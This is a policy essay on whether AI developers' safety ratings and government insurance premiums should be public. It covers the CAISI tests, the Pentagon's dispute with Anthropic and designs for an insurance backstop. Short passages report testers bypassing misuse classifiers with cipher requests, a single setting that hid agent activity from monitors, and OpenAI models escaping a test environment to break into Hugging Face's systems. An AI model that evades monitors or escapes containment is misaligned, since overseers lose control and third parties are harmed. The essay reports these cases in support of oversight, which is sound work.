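In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department that tests AI models, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the comparison. The evaluation also covered price, performance and how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced it as proof that American AI was ahead and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

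Any business DeepSeek lost afterwards would be hard to attribute to the safety result. Australia, Taiwan and several American states had banned DeepSeek from government devices months earlier, mostly because of fears about data security. A company that avoided DeepSeek that autumn may have been worried about weak safeguards, the Chinese government or further bans.

In July 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, published test results for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. One test in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measures whether a model, when given a software flaw, can build a complete working attack on it. Kimi K3's overall score was 32.2%, while leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

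A low hacking score is good news for anyone who would have to pay for a catastrophe, because the model can do less harm if misused. Shen's headline presented the score as a sign that a Chinese company was trailing its rivals. Both readings are reasonable, since a model that can write attacks is usually good at other programming too. A developer might therefore win customers when a government calls its model dangerous, whereas a bank gets no such benefit from a CAMELS rating of 4.

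China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot released an upgraded model in October and deliberately limited the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed cyberattack material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up only a small part of the gain. The July assessment probably didn't prompt even this limited restraint, because it had found Kimi K3 much weaker at hacking than its rivals.

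The assessment did not hold Moonshot back either. In *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Franzen (2026) expected the new model to become the best one whose weights anyone can download. According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), it had done so by early December.

Shen notes that the assessment named Kimi K3 but none of the American models. This may be because anyone can download and test a model with public weights, whereas CAISI needs an American developer's cooperation to examine an unreleased one. But as long as officials name only foreign developers, these tests cannot show how an American developer would fare if its own government published a bad result.

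### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had much larger consequences. In autumn 2025 the department demanded permission to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply the department on the grounds that it was essential to national security. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts both threats, which are hard to reconcile.

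On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, gave the written justification in a four-page memorandum on 2 March. He argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, that the model might contain backdoors, and that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

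These grounds concerned safety only in a narrow sense. Michael worried that the department could not rely on its supplier, not that Claude might cause a disaster. There was little evidence even for that worry. The department and its cloud providers test each Claude model before using it, and Anthropic cannot access a model once they have installed it. In court the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The department itself had given the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

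Federal agencies obeyed quickly. The Treasury and the State Department moved to drop Claude, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched its Food and Drug Administration work to a competitor's model. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and some investors raised similar concerns. Anthropic feared losing between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and billions of dollars of its total revenue for 2026. The court suspended the measures on 26 March, after four weeks, so the largest losses were still forecasts, which Anthropic, as the plaintiff, had good reason to stress.

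Little of this reaction looks like the stigma of a safety grade. A contractor who thought Claude perfectly safe still had to consider dropping it, because Hegseth had threatened the contractor's business. The letters from business customers are closer to stigma, but the customers asked about the repercussions of dealing with Anthropic, which suggests that they feared the government more than the model. An economist studying a downgraded bank would also struggle to isolate the effect of stigma, because the bank loses legal powers as well as reputation.

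The government did not treat Claude as dangerous either. On 4 March, after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. In April the company briefed officials on Mythos, a new model with strong hacking abilities, and news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it.

### Two courts, two answers

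The department had used two different laws to exclude Anthropic, so two courts reviewed its decision. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and broken the first of the two laws. The Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says* reported in September that Michael still applied the label.

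On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law, two to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority thought Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covered a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions.

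The majority's concern has some merit. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier of vital technology creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. That is a sensible reason to choose another supplier, which the department was always free to do. It is a weaker reason to apply the label, which is meant for sabotage by an adversary. CCIA, a technology trade association, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling stretches the term and leaves contractors less certain of what might lead to the same treatment.

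On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. For now, the second designation keeps Anthropic out of the department's covered purchases, while Lin's ruling against the wider bans still stands.

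The case may matter more for candour than for stigma. In January Amodei had emailed the department that Anthropic's proposed limits came from its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". He was telling a government customer what his product could not safely do, which is the kind of information an insurer would want. Lin found that the public criticism had provoked the punishment, and that the private talks had stayed respectful. But another developer could easily conclude that it is safer not to raise such limits at all. Interested parties have made similar predictions. In asking for the rehearing, Anthropic said that companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In California, 38 employees of AI companies warned the court that the government's actions would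 discourage professional debate about catastrophic misuse.

### A European list and an American report card

The European Union's AI Act has a separate class for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, but the developer can contest this, and the European Commission can add models on other grounds. Developers of such models must test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers and report serious incidents. The Commission must publish a list of these models.

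The list is about safety, but being on it implies no criticism of a particular developer. It also reveals very little, because the main criterion is the size of the training run, which outsiders can often estimate. The research group Epoch AI had already counted more than 30 models above the threshold by mid-2025. The list doesn't separate careful developers from careless ones, so it gives customers no reason to switch. If anything, a developer might be embarrassed to be missing from it, since its absence would suggest its models had fallen behind.

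The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that called in 2023 for a pause in training powerful AI systems, has published an index since December 2024 that gives developers letter grades for their safety practices. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, including Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, got grades in the D range.

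The grades do not seem to have hurt any developer much. In January 2026, a month after receiving a D, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion. The D evidently did not deter investors, though xAI might have raised the money on better terms with a higher grade. Anthropic had the highest score in the index when the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, so its grade did not protect it from a government that objected to its restrictions. These are only two cases.

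It is harder to tell whether developers' conduct has improved. Between the index's first edition and that of December 2025, OpenAI's grade rose from D+ to C+, and Meta's rose from an F into the D range. Some of this may reflect safer practices, but the institute also changed its criteria between editions, and new rules in Europe and California were pushing developers to publish more about their safety work. Because the panel relies on public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, a developer can improve its grade by publishing a policy it already had. Researchers have not shown that the index changed any developer's sales, funding or conduct.

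The institute also cannot fine the companies it grades, cancel their contracts or raise their premiums, and investors may discount its views because it campaigns against the companies' plans. A government insurer would have money at stake in the rates it set, so the mild response to the institute's grades is weak evidence that the market would react as mildly to an official rate.

### Testing in private

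Government testers examine American models too, mostly in private. In August 2024 CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before and after release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how both companies later gave American and British testers non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that detect attempted misuse. The testers bypassed these filters in several ways, such as writing requests in cipher, and the companies used the results to strengthen their safeguards.

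Here a safety judgment changed conduct without any pressure from customers or investors. But the public knows about these tests because the companies wrote about them, and a developer that had ignored a tester's warning would have been less keen to publicise it. Readers therefore can't tell from these successes how often private testing works.

Outside assessors have since gained deeper access to the companies. In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent one employee to Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the system that monitors AI agents working inside the company. The employee found that changing a single setting could hide an agent's activity from the monitors. METR thought hardly anyone without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems would have noticed the flaw.

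In July OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, then spent two days planning an investigation and six days carrying it out at OpenAI's offices. They could not question the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

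### Who decides what the public reads

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) discusses the terms on which developers might let in such assessors and sets out four levels of disclosure.

| What the assessors publish | What outsiders learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not even that a review took place | No public pressure to fix faults |
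| A statement | The developer's name, the purpose and the dates | Readers may mistake taking part for passing |
| A summary report | Also the main findings, the access given, the limitations and the recommendations | Readers cannot check the evidence |
| A detailed report | Also the methods, the supporting evidence and the open questions | More work, and more risk of exposing secrets |

At the two higher levels, the developer could see the report before publication, correct factual errors and ask the assessors to remove sensitive details within a fixed time. Under limits Amodei has proposed, the developer could remove information that is commercially sensitive, legally privileged, confidential to someone else or useful to an attacker, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. The exception for commercially sensitive information is the weak point, because almost any bad finding could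 reduce a developer's sales. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest that the assessors keep editorial control and state whether a redaction affects their conclusions.

The paper also considers an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication of the findings altogether. Such a clause reliably hides a bad result only if outsiders don't know that the review took place, and here the public would still learn its purpose and dates. Suppose assessors review ten developers and find serious faults at four. Three of the four block the findings, and so does one of the six sound developers, to protect a trade secret. An outsider who sees a review without findings should raise the chance of serious faults from 40% to 75%. A sound developer therefore has the same reason to publish as a well-rated bank that is free to disclose its rating.

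Developers have agreed to different publication terms. For a METR report on the risks from developers' internal use of AI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied non-public information and let METR publish without their approval. METR left out some supporting context without marking each omission. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the review's scope and terms. The published report still explained the evidence and how much the redactions mattered. Charnock and colleagues think future agreements should bar developers from blocking publication, and they recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter.

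### Does confidentiality make developers more willing?

Charnock and colleagues accept that publishing less may make developers more willing to host assessors. The reasoning is sound up to a point. A developer that volunteers for a published review takes a reputational risk that a rival can avoid by refusing. The review could also produce evidence for lawsuits against the developer. A federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and a private assessor's notes on an AI developer might not be any better protected. Bank supervisors, by contrast, have a special legal privilege that protects their reports.

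The evidence that developers want more control when the subject is more embarrassing is much weaker than the reasoning. OpenAI had wide power to redact in the investigation that touched on its worst security failure, which fits the claim but doesn't show that OpenAI would have refused without that power. It might have agreed anyway, because the hacking of Hugging Face was already public and turning the investigators away would have looked bad.

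Confidentiality is evidently not essential for every developer. Four of the largest gave METR private information without demanding a veto. Amodei promised assessors ongoing access to Anthropic after METR had already found flaws in the company's monitoring, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later promised them access like an employee's. But these companies had chosen to take part, and Anthropic in particular markets itself on safety. The developers most likely to be put off by publication are the ones that have never let outside assessors in, and nobody has offered them the same review under different terms to see which they would accept.

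A chief executive who agrees to a review can promise access to every office and message channel, but can't guarantee that staff will be frank. Charnock and colleagues expect that staff may tell assessors things in casual conversation that they have not told their managers, but that some may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions out of the assessors' sight. At the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, even the inspectors became less frank when their reports circulated among the utilities.

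Continuous assessments could provide better evidence, because assessors who stayed while the publication terms changed could count self-reported problems before and after the change. Outsiders cannot do this for banks. Illinois already requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, so a developer's willingness to let one in will matter less there than what its staff tell the auditor.

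## Charging AI developers openly different premiums for a government backstop

No government yet insures frontier AI developers against catastrophe, so this case is only a proposal, and any account of how people would react to it is partly guesswork. But private insurance leaves a gap that a government backstop could fill. When Anthropic filed a prospectus in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, it warned that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of the whole insurance industry (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, worries that private insurers are already backing away.

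Several plans for a backstop borrow from American nuclear law. As Trout and colleagues describe it, ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from a nuclear accident, the plant owners together cover about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler 2025) proposes the same three layers for AI. The nuclear scheme is a poor guide to pricing, though, because an owner could not lower the government's fee by running the plant more carefully. The government set the fee by multiplying the plant's maximum power output by a fixed number.

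### Trout's plan

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government cover AI developers' liability for disasters too large to insure privately, in return for a risk-based fee on each training run. Any developer that trained a model above a certain size would have to join. Trout measures size by effective compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

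A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do. It would estimate how likely each one is by surveying experts regularly, perhaps yearly. Most respondents would be independent, but developers would also take part. A developer that skipped the latest survey could not train a new frontier model. Trout includes developers because an agency would struggle to find out what they know about their own models. A developer can also report that a risk is 1% without revealing the trade secret behind the estimate.

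Respondents might be lazy or dishonest, so Trout would pay them according to the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer it. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. If 30% of experts say a certain disaster is likelier than one in 200, and the typical prediction was 15%, that answer is twice as common as expected and scores ln(2), or about 0.69. The opposite answer, given by 70% when people expected 85%, scores about −0.19. People who hold a view tend to expect it to be more common than other people do, so each respondent's honest opinion is the one most likely to be surprisingly common. This works only if respondents believe most of the others are honest.

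Developers have a reason to understate their own risk, since they pay the fee. Trout suggests either greatly raising the survey's rewards or ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee. With the second option, each developer's fee would depend partly on its rivals' answers, so developers would gain by making each other look dangerous. Trout sees some benefit in this incentive, because it would make it harder for developers to agree to understate everyone's risk.

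Trout does not discuss whether anyone besides the developer would see its fee, but publishing the fees could damage the survey. The plan would forbid participants from polling experts shortly before the official survey, because the scoring rule needs predictions based on people's own knowledge rather than a recent poll. A published list of last year's fees would be much like the results of such a poll. It would be less current, but respondents would still know roughly what the others thought.

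The July 2026 insurance report by Trout and colleagues suggests that governments could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon or mount a cyberattack. No private tester could produce such scores. In *a blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI similarly points to classified intelligence and weapons expertise that only the government has. The insurer would then base premiums partly on results that it could not publish and that developers might not be allowed to see.

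### What two premiums would imply

In a hypothetical example, the government gives two developers $10 billion of cover each for a year, charging developer A $20 million and developer B $60 million. If each premium equals the expected loss, and any disaster would use up the whole $10 billion, then A has a 0.2% chance of a disaster that year and B has a 0.6% chance.

Insurers usually add a loading, an extra charge for costs, profit and uncertainty. A government might instead subsidise the cover. Readers who do not know which it has done can easily misjudge the risk from the premium.

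| What the premium consists of | A's implied chance | B's implied chance |
|---|---|---|
| The expected loss | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Half the expected loss (a subsidy) | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Twice the expected loss | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| The expected loss plus $10 million of fixed costs | 0.1% | 0.5% |

With the fixed cost, B is five times as risky as A, although it pays only three times as much.

Private investors would probably want a much larger loading. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) propose that developers issue catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn high interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. In their AI Frontiers article, they assume that investors would want the expected loss plus four to six times that amount. At that price, A would pay $100 million to $140 million a year for its $10 billion of cover, and B would pay $300 million to $420 million.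 They would tie each developer's price to a public index of its safety practices, so their proposal comes closer than Trout's to openly different rates.

B's higher premium need not mean a higher chance of disaster. A 6% chance of a $1 billion loss also costs $60 million on average. Under Trout's plan, B might have trained three models that year while A trained one, or it might have trained a single much larger model. A newspaper would probably still report that the government considers B three times as dangerous.

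The extra $40 million would hardly matter to a large developer. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 million every five hours. If the extra premium were secret, it would be a much weaker incentive than the one a small bank faces when a rating of 4 raises its premium by nearly 5% of its profit. The government could add pressure by publishing the rates, and it could also sell more cover. At the same rates, about $170 billion of cover would make the gap between A and B equal to 1% of Anthropic's yearly revenue. That is a large promise, but a serious catastrophe could cost more. Trout and colleagues put the direct health losses from COVID-19 in the United States at over $10 trillion.

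### Secrecy with only a few payers

A government that kept the rates secret would probably still report how much money the scheme collected. In the example the total is $80 million, so A could subtract its own $20 million and learn that B paid $60 million, and B could do the same. If a third developer paid $30 million, A would know only that the other two paid a total of $90 million. But if one of those two advertised its low rate, A could work out the other's.

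Securities law may also require some developers to disclose their rates. Companies that sell shares to the American public must describe the main risks to their business and may not make their statements misleading by leaving out facts. A $40 million fee is too small by itself to matter to most investors, but a developer that praised its own safeguards while paying triple its rival's rate might have to disclose that rate. Congress could prevent this by making the rate confidential, much as regulators have done with bank ratings, but investors would then buy shares without information the government had.

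More developers now face these rules. SpaceX, which owns xAI (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026), listed its shares in June. OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO the same month (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026), and Parekh (*AI: Reset to Zero*, 2026) expects it to go public next year, after Anthropic. Public filings already give investors details of insurance. Anthropic's prospectus disclosed promises to cover other parties' losses without limit, and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully pay (Sellers, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, 2026). Google is a much larger company and could more easily hide a premium among its other costs, so the rules would mainly expose the premiums of specialised developers.

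### Could there be a run on an AI developer?

An AI developer has no depositors, and it would be hard for departing customers to drain Anthropic's cash quickly. Mowshowitz reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. If customers worth 30% of its revenue left and its costs stayed the same, it would lose about $20 billion a year, which its cash could cover for more than six years.

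Anthropic's weak point is its commitment to spend about $800 billion on computing, around six times its cash. It can pay only if its revenue keeps growing or investors keep funding it, so the companies that build and rent out data centres depend on its future as a lender would. If a developer could spare $60 billion, and ten suppliers could each demand $10 billion of security once they lost confidence, the first six to ask would be safe and the other four would get nothing. Each supplier would therefore want to ask early, like a depositor in a bank run.

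Whether suppliers can do this depends on their contracts, and they would be tempted to write a published rate into them. A lender might add a clause letting it demand collateral if the official rate goes above 0.5%. The insurer AIG had no depositors to speak of either, but in September 2008 it had to post billions of dollars of extra collateral because credit-rating agencies had downgraded it. The government could forbid contracts that refer to its rates, at least for a few years. That would remove the most dangerous route to a run while still letting people read the rates.

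Business customers differ from bank depositors in two ways. A company that switches from developer B to developer A takes nothing from B's other customers, unlike a depositor in a run. Those customers may even get faster service if computing capacity is scarce. The company also gains little safety by switching, because a catastrophe caused by B's model could harm anyone, including A's customers, and one company's departure would barely change the chance of it.

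Unlike a bank's bondholders, the people who would suffer most from an AI catastrophe generally have no contract with the developer to cancel. This weakens the case for publishing rates as well as the case against. Publishing a developer's rate would bring much less market discipline than publishing the same information about a bank, unless customers had some other reason to care.

B's customers might have a reason to worry about its rate. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases, cancel them or demand more protection in their contracts. Companies use a prospectus to list everything that might go wrong, so this is weak evidence that customers would leave. Fear of being sued is a stronger reason. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found legal experts unsure whether the developer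 or the company using a model would pay for the harm it did. Trout would make developers alone liable for these disasters, which would give B's customers much less reason to worry.

### Insurers and plaintiffs

Private insurers would probably react more strongly than customers, because they have so little other information. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It concludes that the clearest new problem is the failure of a model on which many policyholders depend, because the insurer would face all the claims at once. An insurer exposed to such a failure would welcome an official estimate of which model was riskier.

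An insurer could then charge B's customers more, or refuse to cover losses from B's models. If 10,000 businesses using B's models each paid an extra $10,000 a year for their own insurance, the total would be $100 million, more than B's whole government premium. Even a customer with no fear of a catastrophe would have a financial reason to switch developers. If the official rate was wrong, all the insurers relying on it would make the same mistake.

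Insurers already treat developers' public statements as signals. Liberty's head of cyber insurance used that word for the catastrophe risk warning in Anthropic's IPO prospectus (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is "a signal"*). An official premium would be harder to dismiss than a warning that a company included out of legal caution.

Plaintiffs would find a rate even more useful. After Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", *Anthropic warns its AI could end humanity* (Lucas, 2026) predicted that the phrase would turn up in lawsuits. A premium can prove much more about a particular decision than a general warning can. American judges sometimes decide whether a company was negligent by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would have prevented. If a precaution would have cut B's annual chance of a $10 billion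 disaster from 0.6% to 0.2%, it was worth $40 million a year. A plaintiff who learned that B had refused to spend $10 million on it could make most of the argument for negligence with the government's own figures.

Keeping the rate secret might not prevent this unless Congress also gave it a legal privilege like the one that protects bank examinations. Such a privilege is less necessary under Trout's plan than under others, because developers would be liable whether or not they were careless. Plaintiffs would not need to prove negligence, though they might still use the rate to seek punitive damages.

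### What developers would tell the insurer

Officials have also started to worry about developers' candour. On 9 October 2026 President Trump's AI task force announced that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and threatened unspecified consequences for delay. Five weeks later task force officials recommended easing liability to encourage disclosure, as Eastland (2026) reported in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*. They seem to have concluded that threats alone would not be enough.

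Premiums that rise with bad news create the same problem, and publishing them makes it much worse. If B discovers a flaw that would raise its premium from $20 million to $60 million, reporting it costs $40 million. If the insurer has a 30% chance of finding the flaw anyway, hiding it costs $12 million on average. Reporting would become cheaper than hiding only if B faced a fine of more than about $93 million if caught. If the higher premium became public and cost B another $1 billion of business, the fine would have to exceed $2.4 billion. The $1 billion is invented, but with any large loss of business the insurer would need either very heavy fines or a promise not to raise the rate for flaws that developers reported themselves.

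Publishing the rates would weaken the survey in Trout's plan in a similar way. Axios reported in June that Anthropic might go public at a valuation of more than $1 trillion. At $1 trillion, a published rate that lowered the share price by 1% would cost shareholders $10 billion, 250 times the $40 million difference between the two premiums. Survey rewards large enough to outweigh a $40 million fee would be far too small to outweigh that loss. Many of the engineers who know most about the model own shares in the company. Some might still welcome a bad rate because it would help them win an argument with their managers, but a private notice to the managers could do the same.

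Rivals would have more reason to exaggerate B's risk. Trout's main defence, making sure that most respondents are independent, helps a good deal. If developers supplied a tenth of the answers and all of them put B's risk at 2%, while everyone else said 0.6%, the average would rise only to 0.74%, adding $14 million to B's premium. The median would not move, so an insurer worried about sabotage could use that instead. But independent experts may hear a good deal about B from its competitors.

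### Legislators and foreign governments

A legislature might use published rates for purposes the insurer never intended. It could bar developers with rates above 0.5% from government contracts, or require them to get a licence before training another model. B would then care far more about getting from 0.6% to 0.49% than about any improvement after that, and the insurer would face great pressure to lower B's rate. Such a rule might still be better than one where legislators pick a threshold with no estimate of risk.

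Foreign governments could cite a high American rate as an official reason to exclude a company they already wanted to keep out. Chinese developers outside the scheme would have no rate, which careless buyers might mistake for a sign of low risk. Hostile governments could also use high rates to identify the developers whose models were easiest to steal. The insurer could leave security weaknesses out of the published rate, but the rate would then mislead everyone else.

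### When readers draw the wrong conclusion

Some customers might prefer the developer with the higher premium. Suppose A's model has a 1% chance of attracting a serious attempt at misuse that it could carry out, and its safeguards fail a fifth of the time. B's more capable model has a 6% chance, but its safeguards fail only a tenth of the time. The chances of a disaster are again 0.2% and 0.6%. B's safeguards fail half as often as A's, yet B pays three times as much because its model can do more harm. Trout's plan would tie the fee even more closely to capability, because the fee depends on the effective compute used in training. A developer's sales team could present a large fee as proof that its model was the most powerful.

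The premium would still be useful, because the higher price is correct if B's model is more dangerous, however well B guards it. But an insurer that wanted publicity to improve safeguards would do better to publish separate figures for how capable the model is and how well the developer protects it.

A low rate could cause the opposite problem if people took it as government certification that a developer is safe. Developer A would surely advertise that it paid a third of what developer B did. Yet a 0.2% annual chance of a $10 billion disaster adds up to about 2% over ten years, which is too high to call safe. The low rate would also soon be out of date if B's customers moved to A and A's risk grew with its use.

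*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a certificate that would be more like a seal of approval than a premium is. Private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers that opted in, and certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. A certificate means that a developer has met a standard, whereas a lower premium means only that its expected losses are lower than another developer's. Readers may well confuse the two, and a rule against advertising rates would reduce the confusion only if journalists also stopped reporting them.

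### Lobbying, favours and punishment

If rates were public, developers charged more would know which lower rate to lobby for. B could save $40 million a year by persuading officials that it deserved A's rate, and could gain far more if the high rate was driving away business. Developers already lobby lawmakers. In October Anthropic presented them with its own draft of an AI safety bill, according to *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Ghaffary, 2026). That is ordinary lobbying, and perhaps useful to lawmakers, but in a dispute over rates, an insurer's staff would have to defend a contested estimate of the risk of a disaster that has never happened against companies with far more experts.

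The easiest response would be to charge every developer the same premium. If A and B each paid $40 million, the government would collect the same total, but neither developer would save anything by becoming safer. A would pay $20 million more than before, so it would have some reason to oppose the change. If the government instead cut B's premium to $20 million and taxpayers covered the difference, A would lose nothing and might not object. A legal requirement that the scheme raise a fixed total would therefore help protect the different premiums, because lowering one developer's premium would mean raising another's.

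Secrecy makes this kind of lobbying less visible and, worse, makes it easier for officials to punish or favour particular developers. An official who disliked a developer's public criticism could triple its premium and attribute the rise to a classified test. The developer could not check the score or compare its treatment with its rivals'. This worry is plausible because a court has ruled that the government unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. A secret favour would be even harder to detect, because only the developer that gained would know of it.

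An appeal body whose members could see every developer's rate and the classified scores would partly protect developers from being charged high rates as punishment. It would do less to prevent low rates given as favours unless it also reviewed rates that nobody had appealed. In July the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet AI models with help from the industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Such a regulator might set rates with less influence from politicians but more from developers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent currently prefers relying on existing liability law to making new rules, so any such scheme is unlikely to start soon.

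The government could also leave more of the risk assessment to the developers. A 2025 post on Oxford Law Blogs describes shared residual liability, under which each developer would pay part of the cost of a rival's catastrophe. If A had to pay half of any loss that B caused, B's risk would cost A $30 million a year on average, more than A's own premium in the example. A would then have reason to share safety research with B and press it to improve. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), by Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist, proposes a mutual insurer that would review its members' incidents and enforce standards. No official would have to publish a grade. But the members are fierce competitors, and a few large companies that meet to discuss one another's costs may use the meetings to collude.

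### Comparing the designs

A government that did set different rates would have several options between publishing everything and nothing. All of them depend on requiring every developer to take part, so that belonging to the scheme carries no stigma.

| Design | Incentive to become safer | What outsiders could learn | Who could hold the insurer to account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open rates | The premium plus everyone's reaction to it | The insurer's opinion of each developer, at once | Anyone, though without the private evidence |
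| Secret rates | The premium alone | Little, unless totals or company filings give a rate away | Auditors and judges with access |
| Public formula, private inputs | The premium, and developers know what would lower it | Private inputs, if a rate gets out | Outsiders can test the formula but not the inputs |
| Broad bands | Strong near the edge of a band, weak inside it | Roughly where each developer stands, if the bands are public | Outsiders can spot only large favours |
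| Delayed publication | The premium now and some reputation later | Little about current models, more about a company's habits | Anyone, after the delay |
| Equal premiums, private conditions | Depends on how firmly the insurer enforces the conditions | Nothing from the price, perhaps something from delayed launches | Auditors only |
| Pooled anonymous data | None for any particular developer | Very little if there are many contributors | Outsiders can check the overall estimates |

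If the premium formula is public, anyone who learns a developer's premium may be able to work out its classified score. Suppose the premium is $10 million plus $10 million for each point of a classified score from 1 to 5. A developer that paid $20 million must have scored 1, and one that paid $60 million must have scored 5. The same calculation can reveal a small bank's rating, but for AI developers it could reveal which model would be most useful to a terrorist.

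Premium bands work better in a scheme with thousands of members than in one with five, where they conceal little. If the insurer puts developers A and B in different bands, the public learns that B is worse, which is most of what B wanted to conceal. If it puts them in the same band, they pay the same premium and the incentive disappears.

Delaying publication looks more promising for AI than for banks, because developers replace their models so often. A rate published two years late would concern models that few customers still used. Suppliers would have little reason to demand collateral over it, while researchers could see whether the insurer had favoured anyone and whether the developers it rated riskier had more incidents. Plaintiffs would still benefit, since lawsuits can take years. The delay would also do little to protect a developer whose high rate came from a careless culture,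 which lasts longer than a model.

Under equal premiums with private conditions, the insurer would threaten delay instead of charging more. It could charge A and B $40 million each but refuse to cover B's next training run until B had repaired its monitoring. If a new model would raise revenue by 5% at a company of Anthropic's size, holding it back for a month would cost the company about $280 million, seven times the gap between A's and B's premiums when they are charged differently. The threat of delay is probably a stronger incentive than a higher premium, and B would know exactly what to fix. But officials could privately stop a company's most important project, so this design needs closer auditing than any of the others.

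### Pooling estimates, as terrorism insurers do

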